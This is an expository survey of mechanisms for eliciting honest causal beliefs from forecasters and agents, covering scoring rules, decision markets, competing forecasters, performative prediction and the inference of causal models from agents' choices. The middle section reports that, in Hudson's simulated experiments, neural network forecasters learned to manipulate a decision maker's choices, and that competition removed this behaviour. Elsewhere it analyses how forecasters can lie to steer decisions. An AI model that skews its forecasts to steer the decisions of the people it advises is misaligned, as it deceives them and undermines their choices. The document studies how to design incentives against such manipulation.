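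A fixed gift of shares reveals only the recommendation, because the expert has no reason to say how well it expects the project to go. To learn this too, the designer sells shares at rising prices. Othman and Sandholm's payment can be written as 2ry − r², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An expert who reports r in effect buys 2r shares, each of which pays y. If the next share costs q/2 once the expert holds q of them, with fractions of a share allowed, the total cost of 2r shares is r². The expert keeps buying until the price reaches the value it puts on a share, which is p. It then holds 2p shares, so the designer can read its belief from the size of the purchase. (The simplest rule in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper is half this size.)

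An expert who gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit would recommend it and buy 4/3 of a share for 4/9. The expected value of those shares is 8/9, so the expected gain is 4/9. The same expert gives wind a 2/5 chance, so recommending wind would bring an expected gain of at most 4/25. The prices must be the same whatever the expert recommends, because cheaper shares in wind could make wind the better deal for the expert even though it is the worse investment for the company.

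Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that no payment can elicit more than this from a single expert. If there are several possible outcomes, the designer can strictly reward honesty about the expected utility of the recommended action, but not about its variance or the probability of a particular outcome. In their example of what goes wrong, the best action makes all m outcomes equally likely, while another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under a quadratic score for the whole distribution, an honest expert expects 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the other.

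The general proof first shows that an honest expert's expected pay can depend only on expected utility. If two actions were equally good for the designer but paid the expert differently, the expert would still prefer the better-paid one after it became very slightly worse for the designer. The second step fixes one report that gives every outcome some chance, and considers all the beliefs with the same expected utility as that report. Experts with these beliefs all expect the same pay if they are honest, so none of them can expect more than that from the fixed report. An expert who believes the fixed report expects exactly that amount. But a report's expected pay is linear in the expert's probabilities, and a linear function that reaches its maximum at an interior point must be constant. So every expert in this group can give the fixed report instead of their own without losing anything.

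A designer who consults several experts must also bar them from selling shares short, since short-sellers profit from failure. The designer therefore can't pay traders for the change in score, as the markets described earlier do. Under the rule above, a trader who lowers solar's chance from 2/3 to 1/3 would end up with −2/3 of a share, and would want the company to choose an investment that fails. But without short-selling, the designer pays for some useless advice. An expert who merely repeats that solar has a 2/3 chance still expects to gain 4/9. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay in advance, according to how valuable the expert's information is likely to be.

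### What the designer learns

With this approach, the designer learns which action the agent thinks is best and what the agent expects from it. That may be enough for a company deciding on an investment. But a causal effect is the difference between the results of two interventions, and the designer learns what the agent expects from only one of them.

Suppose a designer wants people to sleep well and can either make them exercise or stop them from exercising. An agent that believes M1, in which exercise causes good sleep, puts the probability of good sleep at 0.8 with exercise and 0.2 without, so it recommends exercise and reports 0.8. An agent that believes M2, in which good sleep causes exercise, puts the probability at 0.5 either way and reports 0.5. The designer can tell these two agents apart. But a third agent may think that 80 per cent of people sleep well whether or not they exercise.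 It is indifferent between the two actions, so it may also recommend exercise and report 0.8. From that answer, the designer can infer only that the agent thinks exercise raises the probability of good sleep by between 0 and 0.8. To find out what the agent expects if nobody exercises, the designer would have to be willing to stop everyone from exercising.

Shares also require the designer to put a value on the outcome. Hudson objects that people find it very hard to specify fully what they want, and that an outcome might change the designer's values or ability to report them. The designer has to value only the outcome that occurs, and only afterwards, which weakens the objection. But it is still serious if the agent could influence that valuation.

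Shares also don't work as described if the expert already prefers one action for its own reasons. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) shows that if those preferences are private and could accompany any belief, a mechanism that elicits only beliefs cannot use the reported beliefs to choose the action.

### Competition between forecasters

Several researchers have tried to get more information without a lottery. Methods such as proxies, competition between forecasters and randomisation reveal different things, so a designer who wants to know causal beliefs can't swap one for another. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), however, describes them as interchangeable ways of scoring a forecast against something the forecaster can't influence.

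Hudson's proposal needs at least two agents. Each forecasts the result of every action. For each action, the designer believes the more favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this an optimistic decision rule. With two agents, each agent's reward is its own score minus the other's. An easily predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither agent gains by steering the designer towards it.

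In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose that both agents know the true chances, 0.5 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse, and that the designer uses the quadratic score. If both report only 0.2 for the better action, the designer takes the worse one. If either agent then switches to the honest 0.5, the designer believes this more favourable forecast and takes the better action, and the honest agent expects to win 0.3² = 0.09 from the other. If one agent exaggerates the worse action's chance to 0.6, the designer takes that action, and an honest rival expects to win 0.35², or about 0.12. Hudson proves that whenever no agent can gain by changing its report alone, the designer takes the best action and every agent reports that action's chance honestly.

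Competition reveals the full probability distribution for the chosen action, whereas shares reveal only its expected utility. It also lets the designer use a symmetric score without telling the agents what the designer wants. The agents still have no positive reason to be honest about the action not taken, but there is sometimes a limit to how far they can lie. With a logarithmic score, if one agent gives the worse action less than about a 0.08 chance, the other can claim slightly more than 0.5 for it, get the designer to take it, and win on average despite its own exaggeration. With the quadratic score, any forecast from 0 to 0.5 in the example is safe from this threat.

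To get honest forecasts of untaken actions, Hudson considers a stricter decision rule: the designer takes an action on which the agents disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action with the best forecast. The only stable outcome is then for the agents to be honest about every action, and the designer always takes the best one. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a single agent. But the slightest error in any agent's forecast creates a disagreement, and the designer then takes an action regardless of how good it is.

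Competition between agents can also be combined with a milder lottery over actions. Hudson shows that, under some conditions on the decision rule, the agents have a strict incentive to be honest about every action that has a positive chance of being chosen. The designer can therefore limit the lottery to actions they would be willing to take at random if they knew the truth. With a single agent, the designer must generally give even a disastrous action some chance of being chosen.

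The theory assumes that all the agents know the same true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters report honestly, but the first correctly gives solar a 1/3 chance of profit while the second mistakenly gives it 2/3. Both give wind 2/5. The optimistic company believes the 2/3 and invests in solar, although the first forecaster knew that wind was the better choice. The first forecaster has no reason to object, because it expects to win 1/9 from the second.

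In Hudson's experiments, neural networks learned to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. The training rewarded them for influencing its choice as well as for accuracy. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Networks that competed kept improving on both counts, even when random changes to the network made the two sets of forecasts differ. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour a network had already learned. These results suggest the method can still work when the forecasts differ slightly, but they come from a toy environment with randomly generated probabilities.

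Two agents can also divide the work. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best action recommends it and receives a share of the result. A second expert forecasts what that action will do and receives an ordinary quadratic score. The forecaster can't influence the recommendation, so it has no reason to lie. The designer also learns the full distribution for the chosen action, and the two agents can have different information. Unlike Hudson's method, this arrangement requires the designer to put a value on the result.

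### Scoring a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer's proxy method scores forecasts of the designer's own signal instead of the action's result. The theorem on deterministic rules doesn't apply, because it assumes that the designer can score only the result of the action it takes. The method can reward honest forecasts even about actions that nobody carries out.

A designer without a signal of its own can use the agents' signals instead. In one version, the designer gives one agent, the adviser, a share of the profit in return for the adviser's signal, and the other agents forecast that signal. The adviser must not take part in the forecasting or collude with the forecasters. In another version, the designer asks two agents for their signals and rewards them for agreeing. The agents could earn this reward without revealing anything by always giving the same answer, so the designer compares their answers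 over several similar tasks and penalises agreement that doesn't depend on the task. This version doesn't require anyone to observe the result of an action.

Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the signals are equally reliable and independent of one another given the true outcome. In their simulations, agents that learned from repeated decisions between two actions performed about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information, which is encouraging for a designer who wants good decisions.

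Measuring one agent's beliefs is harder, because the designer must know how reliable the agent thinks the signal is. Suppose the designer thinks the signal is right two times out of three, as in the earlier example, but the agent thinks it is right three times out of four. If the agent gives an action a 0.8 chance of success, it forecasts a favourable signal with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, which the designer will misread as a belief of 0.95. An agent that considers the signal worthless always forecasts 0.5, so the designer learns nothing about its causal beliefs.

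### Forecasts that change what people do

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) starts from the more general problem that a public forecast can change its own outcome. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecaster gives a large outbreak more than a 50 per cent chance, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No forecast can then be correct, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* shows that even when a correct forecast exists, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the expert believes.

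Forecasting the outcome separately for each action solves the first of these problems. The forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct forecasts of this kind exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

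The incentive problem remains, and it can be worse than in Othman and Sandholm's example, where the agent lied only about the action not taken. Suppose a manager distrusts any forecast of 95 per cent or more and rejects projects that receive one. An agent is certain that one project will succeed and thinks the alternative has a 50 per cent chance. If the agent reports this honestly, the manager takes the alternative, and the agent expects a quadratic score of 0.75. If it reports 94 per cent for the sure project, the manager takes that project and the agent scores 0.996. The agent does best by lying even about the project that the manager takes and tests. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty for every way a forecast might influence the choice.

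Their first solution is for a designer who always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. It pays the agent

U + Δ × S,

where U is the utility obtained, S is a strictly proper score for the forecast of the action taken, and both lie between 0 and 1. The designer must know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. Steering the designer to a worse action then costs the agent more than Δ in utility and can gain it at most Δ in score. The agent therefore wants the designer to take the best action, and it has a strict incentive to forecast that action's full distribution of outcomes.

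This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that a single expert will reveal only the expected utility, because their proof allows actions to be almost equally good and the known gap excludes such cases. Suppose that Δ is 0.2, that a risky action yields a utility of 1 with probability 0.52 and 0 otherwise, and that a safe action always yields 0.5. With a quadratic score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an honest agent expects an accuracy bonus of about 0.15 on the risky action and the full 0.2 on the safe one. Its expected total is 0.67 for the risky action and 0.70 for the safe one, so it steers the designer to the safe action, which is slightly worse. A designer who knows little about what its actions do will rarely know the gap between them, and if it sets Δ very low as a precaution, the accuracy bonus becomes too small to matter.

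Their other solution removes the agent's preference for predictable actions directly. The expected quadratic loss includes the term p(1 − p), which the agent can reduce only by getting the designer to take a different action. If the designer observes the same action n times, it can estimate that term and subtract it. When m is the proportion of successes, the penalty is

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

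On average this equals (r − p)², the part of the loss due to misreporting. For example, an agent that honestly reports 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.25 if it sees one success and one failure, and a penalty of 0.25 if it sees two successes or two failures. Each case happens half the time, so its average penalty is zero.

An honest agent expects to pay nothing whichever action the designer takes, so it has no reason to steer the choice. But unlike an agent with shares, it also has no reason to want the best action taken. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the lie now leaves the agent's expected pay unchanged, but an agent that lies out of carelessness or spite still leads the designer to the worse action.

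The method also needs at least two observations of an action to score a forecast about it, so it suits a clinic that treats many similar patients better than a company that invests once. If the clinic uses each available treatment some of the time, the agent has a strict incentive to be honest about all of them, and the clinic doesn't need to know the probability of choosing each treatment or divide the scores by it. But if the clinic gives every patient the favoured drug, it can't score any forecast about the alternative.

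## Third approach: infer causal beliefs from choices

A designer can also infer an agent's causal beliefs from its choices, without asking for a forecast. If someone whose only aim is to sleep better takes up running, she presumably believes that exercise improves sleep. The agent has to care about the outcome, but it doesn't have to put its beliefs into numbers, which some agents, such as a program that controls a lawn sprinkler, may be unable to do.

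The idea goes back to Leonard Savage, who later characterised the proper scoring rules. In 1954 he showed that if an agent's choices under uncertainty satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility under probabilities that can be inferred from those choices. Halpern and Piermont extend this kind of theorem to causal models.

### Preferences between interventions

In Halpern and Piermont's framework, an agent compares actions. The simplest actions set some variables to chosen values, as do(X=1) does, or leave everything alone. Conditional actions prescribe one action if the variables' values before the intervention pass a test, and another if they don't. One example is borrowing $1,000,000 if the interest rate is 5 per cent. For any two actions, the designer knows which one the agent prefers, or that it is indifferent between them.

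An agent's indifference between two interventions can reveal a causal belief. For example, an agent wants people to sleep well, and one day a person neither exercises (X=0) nor sleeps well (Y=0). The agent can make the person exercise, do(X=1), or make the person both exercise and sleep well, do(X=1, Y=1). If the agent thinks exercise alone would have made the person sleep well that day, it is indifferent, because the extra intervention on sleep is redundant. If it thinks the person would still have slept badly, it prefers to intervene on both. In general, an agent that is indifferent between do(X=x) and do(X=x, Y=y) in some situation acts as if X=x brings about Y=y in that situation. A situation here includes the values of all outside influences, which together determine what happens under each intervention. The agent's uncertainty is about which situation it is in.

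The axiom that yields probabilities and utilities is called cancellation. It applies to two equally long lists of actions that, in every situation, call for the same interventions the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. If the agent likes each action on the first list, except perhaps the last, at least as much as its counterpart on the second, then it must like the last action on the second list at least as much as the last action on the first. For example, the first list could be "make people exercise on weekdays only" and "make people exercise at weekends only", and the second "make people exercise every day" and "never make people exercise". On any given day, each list calls for exercise once and for nothing once. An agent that prefers weekday exercise to daily exercise therefore can't also prefer weekend exercise to none, because both preferences depend only on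 whether weekend exercise is worth having.

The other axioms give the preferences a causal structure. After any intervention, every other variable must take some value. Setting variables to the values they already have must not change anything else. The influences found by the indifference test must not form a loop. The agent must also be certain about the mechanisms.

Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank actions by expected utility under some causal model, some probability distribution over the outside influences, and some utility for each complete outcome. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to good sleep and −0.3 to exercise. If it believes M1, in which exercise causes good sleep, it expects a utility of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from do(X=1) and 0.2 from do(X=0), so it makes people exercise. If it believes M2, in which good sleep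 causes exercise, it expects 0.2 from do(X=1) and 0.5 from do(X=0), so it doesn't.

The causal model is unique only if, in every situation the agent considers possible, exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test. An agent that doesn't care about sleep is indifferent between do(X=1), do(X=1, Y=0) and do(X=1, Y=1). Both values of Y pass, so the designer can't tell what the agent thinks exercise does to sleep.

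Because the axioms rule out doubts about the mechanisms, they exclude some sensible agents, such as one that considers M1 and M2 equally likely. Treating these doubts as one more outside influence, a switch that determines whether M1 or M2 applies, would violate the ban on loops. Exercise would affect sleep in some situations and sleep would affect exercise in others, and the ban covers all situations together.

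### Bets after an intervention

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, separates the intervention from the reward. The agent first chooses a policy that fixes some variables, then chooses between money bets on the variables left to nature. For example, one bet pays $1 if a man named Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and loses $1 otherwise, and another has the opposite payoffs. An economist could prefer the first bet after observing that Kane chose to get a degree, because that choice suggests ability, but prefer the second if somebody had forced him to get one.

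Under Schenone's definition, an agent believes that one variable causes another if intervening on the first changes which bets the agent prefers on the second while interventions hold all other variables fixed. This definition identifies direct causes. Suppose the agent thinks that ability affects earnings only through education. Changing Kane's ability would then change which bets the agent prefers on his earnings if his education were free to vary, but not if it were held fixed.

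Halpern and Piermont call Schenone's method a statistical approach because it defines causation by dependence rather than by equations. However, the probabilities are those the agent holds after an intervention, so correlation alone doesn't count as causation. Schenone's method yields a graph and a set of probabilities, while Halpern and Piermont's also yields the mechanism for each variable.

Schenone proves that if the agent's bets satisfy three axioms, a unique causal graph underlies them. Causes must not form loops. A variable's direct causes must always carry some information about it that the agent would pay for. If neither of two variables causes the other, they must be independent once the agent knows the causes of both. Schenone also assumes that interventions don't change how much the agent values money, and that the list of variables includes everything that could affect two of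 them at once.

The agent that gives M1 and M2 equal chances fails this test too. Its probability of good sleep is 0.65 if somebody makes people exercise and 0.35 if somebody stops them. By symmetry, its probability of exercise changes in the same way if somebody intervenes on sleep. By Schenone's definition, the agent believes that each variable causes the other, which is a loop.

Schenone's axioms are rules for how an econometric model should treat causes, and Schenone says the aim is not to test them on people in a laboratory. Halpern and Piermont's conditional actions would be even harder to offer people, because someone would have to observe the outside influences to see whether the condition holds.

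### Reconstructing a model from a policy

A computer program can answer thousands of hypothetical questions about what it would do, and Richens and Everitt (2024) examine what such answers reveal in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a decision to maximise a known utility function. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a decision based on what it observes. The designer announces changes to the environment, such as fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random between several of these changes, and observes how the policy changes.

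They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every change of this kind, its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that affects its utility, for almost all decision tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the variance of an outcome and never the expected utility of a decision. The theorem doesn't apply if one policy is best in every environment, because the agent would never need to adapt.

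In the exercise example, the agent must guess whether a person will sleep well, and its utility is 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The designer announces a lottery that will make the person exercise, do(X=1), with probability q and otherwise make them sleep badly, do(Y=0). If M1 is true, the probability of good sleep is 0.8q, so the agent should guess good sleep only if 0.8q > 0.5, i.e. q > 0.625. The designer varies q until the guess changes, then divides 0.5 by that value of q to recover the probability of good sleep under do(X=1), which is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

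The designer then repeats the procedure for do(X=0), using do(Y=1) as the alternative because the agent's guess under do(X=0) is bad sleep. The guess again changes at q = 0.625, which gives a 0.8 chance of bad sleep and so a 0.2 chance of good sleep. The probabilities with and without exercise differ, so exercise affects sleep. If M2 is true, the guess changes only at q = 1 in both cases, so the chance of good sleep is 0.5 with or without exercise, and exercise has no effect.

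With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility. To find the direct causes of a variable, the designer fixes the variables that don't lie between it and the utility, changes them one at a time, and sees which changes alter that variable's probabilities. The designer only has to observe the guesses, not exercise or sleep. But the guesses reveal only what matters to the task. If M2 is true, the guesses show that exercise doesn't affect sleep, but not that sleep affects exercise, because the agent doesn't need to know that to guess well.

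Because real agents are not optimal, Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose *regret*, the expected utility they lose compared with the best policy, stays below some limit. The designer can recover an approximate causal model from such an agent. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the limit, and the model may omit weak causal arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. So in this setting, adapting well to changes requires the same information that a causal model contains. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

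### Decisions with consequences

Richens and Everitt assume that every decision they consider may affect the agent's utility directly, but not through other variables. A guess about sleep fits this assumption because it doesn't change how anybody sleeps. Most practical decisions violate it. For example, a self-driving car's decisions change the traffic it has to drive through.

Ceriscioli and Mohan drop this assumption in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025). In one of their examples, the decision affects X, and the designer wants to know whether X affects Y. The numbers fit an agent that succeeds when its decision matches Y. Its decision changes at q = 5/7, so the same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7 that Y=0 under do(X=0). Under do(X=1) the probability is 0.1, so X affects Y. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*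 (2025), they prove the result for decisions that act through other variables and apply it to sequences of decisions. They also give conditions under which one adaptable agent is enough to recover the whole model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

The algorithm in the earlier paper requires the designer to know in advance which variables the decision affects directly, and it doesn't recover how those variables respond to the decision. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a program that turns on a lawn sprinkler and whose utility depends on the lawn's moisture and the amount of water wasted. The algorithm could not recover from this program's choices how much the sprinkler wets the lawn, which is probably what the owner would ask first.

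Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, infer the effects of actions by changing the agent's goals rather than its environment. The agent can fully observe the environment's state, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The designer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's first action shows which way is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent could choose between aiming for at most 70 successes in 100 attempts at some action and aiming for more than 70, and signal its choice with its first move. By varying the threshold, the designer can work out the action's probability of success.

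If the agent's chance of meeting each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1 reveals the probability to within about 0.06. The error shrinks as the goals get longer. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at about the predicted rate even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it can act optimally with a policy that fits any of them.

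Even perfect performance on long goals can fail to determine the causal graph. If a state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same time, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing the probability of each next state. These probabilities usually fit both a model in which X affects Y and one in which Y affects X. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which model is right to pursue new goals, but it does to cope with interventions on X and Y.

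### Separating beliefs from wants

An agent's choice depends on what it wants as well as what it believes. In the earlier example, an agent that believed M1 and assigned exercise a disutility of 0.3 made people exercise. If it assigned exercise a disutility of 0.7, it would expect a utility of 0.1 from do(X=1) and 0.2 from do(X=0), so it would choose not to make people exercise, as an agent that believed M2 would.

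The same problem affects the reconstruction from policies. Suppose the agent believes M1 but gets a utility of −1 instead of 0 when it guesses good sleep and the person sleeps badly. It now guesses good sleep only if the probability is above 2/3, so its guess changes at q = 0.83 instead of 0.625. A designer who assumes that all wrong guesses are equally bad will calculate 0.5/0.83 = 0.6 and conclude that the agent expects much less from exercise than it does.

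The designer can correct this by measuring the utility first. In a lottery between do(X=1, Y=1) and do(X=1, Y=0), the agent can work out the probability of good sleep without any causal beliefs. If the agent's guess changes when that probability reaches 2/3, the designer learns how much the agent dislikes false optimism and can replace 0.5 with 2/3 in the calculation, which gives 0.8 again. This works if the designer knows everything the agent cares about and can credibly offer to control it. It also takes more questions. Finding one switch point to within 0.01 by repeatedly halving the range takes about seven choices, and each causal effect needs at least two switch points.

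The full set of preferences in Halpern and Piermont's theorem is far larger. With only exercise, sleep and one outside influence, each with two values, there are 8 possible situations and 9 interventions for each, counting the option of doing nothing. A conditional plan assigns one intervention to each situation, so there are 9⁸, or about 43 million, plans. The designer can infer a particular causal belief from a single indifference, but indifference is hard to observe. An agent that has to pick one of two options will do so even if it likes them equally, so the designer must also check whether a small bonus for either option would change its choice.

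### Mistaken agents

The policy theorems recover the true environment of a competent agent. A designer who wants to know an agent's beliefs, including the false ones, needs something else. Suppose an agent believes M1 but the world works as in M2. When the agent faces the lottery between do(X=1) and do(Y=0), its guess changes at 0.625. A designer who assumes the agent is competent will reconstruct M1 and wrongly conclude that exercise improves sleep.

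This agent doesn't contradict the theorem, because its regret is high. When q is just above 0.625, the agent guesses good sleep, but the true probability of good sleep is about 0.31. Guessing bad sleep would be right with probability of about 0.69, so the agent loses about 0.375 in expected utility. The designer can't discover this regret from the guesses alone. Somebody has to run the lottery and see how people sleep, or already know enough about the environment to predict the result.

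Richens and colleagues state that they want to recover the environment, not the agent's subjective model of it. They contrast their result with representation theorems such as Savage's and Halpern and Piermont's, which show only that an agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs. They point out that it may be possible to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, and that this wouldn't mean the agent had learned anything.

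They also show how to recover the agent's beliefs. The designer assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same algorithm then returns the agent's model, with the same limit on the error. In the sleep example, the designer would correctly conclude that the agent believes M1. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has such a model and acts on it consistently. If the agent believes M2 but plans badly, its choices could look like those of an agent that believes M1. Ceriscioli lists the causal beliefs of agents that don't act optimally as a separate problem for future work.

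### A scored forecast is also a choice

The scoring approach also relies on choices, because an agent that reports a probability under the quadratic score is in effect choosing one bet from a menu. The table shows three of the bets available on good sleep under do(X=1), and what each is worth to an agent that believes M1.

| Report | Payment if the person sleeps well | Payment if the person sleeps badly | Expected payment at a probability of 0.8 |
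|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

An agent whose probability is 0.75 values the bets for 0.7 and 0.8 equally, and one whose probability is 0.85 values the bets for 0.8 and 0.9 equally. An agent that picks 0.8 from these three therefore has a probability between 0.75 and 0.85. If the menu includes every number from 0 to 1, a single report reveals the probability exactly. Schenone's agent makes the same kind of bets after an intervention, but here they are arranged so that one choice replaces many.

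The scoring approach lets the designer set the payoffs, so there is no need to work out how much the agent values sleep or dislikes exercise. The designer also doesn't have to assume that the agent is competent. An agent with false beliefs reports them, and an agent that considers M1 and M2 equally likely reports 0.65 without breaking any rule.

In return, the designer has to carry out an intervention and observe the result. Inferring beliefs from choices avoids this when the agent is a program whose policy the designer can inspect, but usually not when the agent is a person. A person who knows that nobody will act on her choices has little reason to make them carefully, so the designer must carry out at least one. If that one is drawn at random from a long list, the designer again risks having to do something unwanted. And knowing the payoffs is enough only if the agent doesn't also care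 about the outcome or what the designer will do with its report.

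## Whether a forecast given the designer's choice measures an effect

A designer who does not want to randomise could ask the agent to forecast what will happen with and without some action, decide for its own reasons whether to act, and score the forecast for the option it chose. The agent's best forecast then depends on why the designer made that choice as well as on what the action does.

Suppose a company decides each month whether to run an advertising campaign. Demand is strong in half of all months. The company meets its sales target with probability 0.8 when demand is strong and 0.2 when demand is weak, and the campaign makes no difference. The manager can see from the order book how strong demand is, and runs the campaign only in strong months. The agent knows all this but can't see the order book.

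The agent's honest conditional forecasts are 0.8 for a month with a campaign and 0.2 for a month without one, because a campaign is a sure sign of strong demand. Its effect forecasts are both 0.5, because a campaign in a randomly chosen month would not change the chance of success. A strictly proper score rewards the conditional forecasts, so the manager gets honest answers but may wrongly conclude that the agent thinks the campaign raises the chance of success by 0.6. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Demand influences both the action and the outcome, so the two are correlated even though neither affects the other.

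### Why a few random decisions are not enough

Suppose a fair coin now decides in 5 per cent of months, and the manager decides in the rest. Both options have a positive chance in every month, so the decision rule has full support. But the forecasts barely change if the manager scores every month. Out of 2,000 months, 1,000 have strong demand. The manager runs a campaign in 950 of these, and the coin adds 25 more. In the 1,000 weak months, only the coin ever produces a campaign, and it does so 25 times. Of the 1,000 campaigns, 975 therefore fall in strong months, and the honest forecast given a campaign is

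0.975 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.785.

| Months that the manager scores | Forecast given a campaign | Forecast given no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no coin | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All, with the coin deciding 5 per cent | 0.785 | 0.215 |
| All, with the coin deciding half | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only those the coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The manager can fix this by scoring only the months in which the coin decides. Demand is strong in half of those months whichever way the coin lands, so both honest forecasts are 0.5.

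Another remedy is to keep every month and, as in the first approach, divide each score by the chance of the action. The manager must use the chance of a campaign given what the order book showed, because dividing every score by the overall chance, one half, would change nothing. That chance is 0.975 in a strong month and 0.025 in a weak one. The 25 campaigns in weak months then count 40 times each, or 1,000 in total, which matches the weighted total for the 975 campaigns in strong months. With strong and weak months weighted equally, the honest forecast is again 0.5. However, the manager must know those chances and record them truthfully, which is harder than tossing a coin and ignoring the other months.

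Full support and an independent draw are therefore separate conditions. The manager who scores every month has full support but not an independent draw. A doctor who tosses a coin between two drugs and never gives a third has an independent draw, but can't test forecasts about the third drug. The draw must be independent in every case that counts towards the score, or the agent will use the action as a clue.

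Papers on the theory of decision markets tend to mention only full support. Wang and Pfeiffer, for example, can leave independence unstated because the chances in their model depend only on the forecasts, so the designer has no order book to consult. *Replication Markets* (2020), on a project where people bet on whether published studies would replicate, proposes a rule that satisfies both conditions by giving every study the same 5 per cent chance of being repeated, whatever anyone thinks of it.

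An independent draw isn't always necessary. If the agent could also see the order book, it would forecast 0.8 in a strong month and 0.2 in a weak month, with or without a campaign. It would learn nothing new from the manager's choice. Much of the argument about betting markets is over whether a designer can assume this.

### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026). Futarchy applies them to government. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes it, people would still choose their goals democratically, including a measure of how well the country is doing, and decision markets on that measure would choose the policies. The organisers refund bets on any policy the government rejects, so a trader cares only about cases in which the government adopts it.

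The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared the resulting prices to observational studies. One real market gave an 18 per cent chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied a 5.4 per cent chance if it didn't. These prices fit two explanations. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between aircraft and then to escalation, or that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one and that such leaders would take other risks.

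Causation can also run backwards, as when a fall in a company's share price leads the board to dismiss its chief executive. Traders can rule this out by betting on the share price two years from now, given a dismissal next month. But Dynomight points out that the dates don't rule out a common cause. A new owner might hate the chief executive enough to dismiss them and wreck the company out of spite. A dismissal would then be evidence of such an owner, and so of a lower share price, even if the chief executive is terrible.

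Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list this problem among the potential difficulties, under the name "decision selection bias". His *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a board knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while speculators know only that the two values lie somewhere in an oval on a graph. The board picks whichever option is worth more, so the price of each option is an average over only those cases in which the board prefers it, and the two averages can come out in the wrong order. Hanson designed this example as a worst case, and shows several other ovals in which the order is right. It is mathematically certain that the order can be wrong, but Hanson's conclusion that it rarely is depends on which ovals resemble real decisions.

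### The theorem about payouts

In 2025 Dynomight added a theorem that no payout formula can make every trader bid their causal belief if the organisers refund all bets whenever the price ends up too low.

Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and z is the outcome that the action produces or would have produced. The payout can be any function of x, y and z, except that if y is below some threshold c, the organisers don't act and the trader gets x back.

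Two traders might both think there is an even chance that the price will close below c. They also agree on how likely each closing price above c is, and both give the action a 0.8 chance of success at any of those prices. They disagree only about what the action would do if the price closed below c, where one gives it a 0.2 chance of success and the other 0.8. Their effect forecasts are therefore 0.5 and 0.8. But traders get their money back when the price closes below c, so any payout formula has the same expected value for both of them. The same bid is best for both, so it can't reveal both effect forecasts.

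*Elicitability* (2025) proves a more general theorem of this kind. A designer who runs a fixed experiment and pays according to its result can elicit only information that follows from the probabilities the agent gives to the possible results. In Dynomight's market, the possible results are a refund, or an action followed by its outcome. The two traders give these the same probabilities, so the designer cannot use payments to tell the traders apart.

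The theorem depends on the refund being certain. It is closely related to the earlier proof that full support is necessary, and the same remedy applies. Dynomight had described one version in 2022, for a market on whether a blogger would readmit a banned commenter after reading the commenter's appeal. The blogger reads every appeal whose market closes above 25 per cent and a random tenth of the others, for which the stakes are ten times as large.

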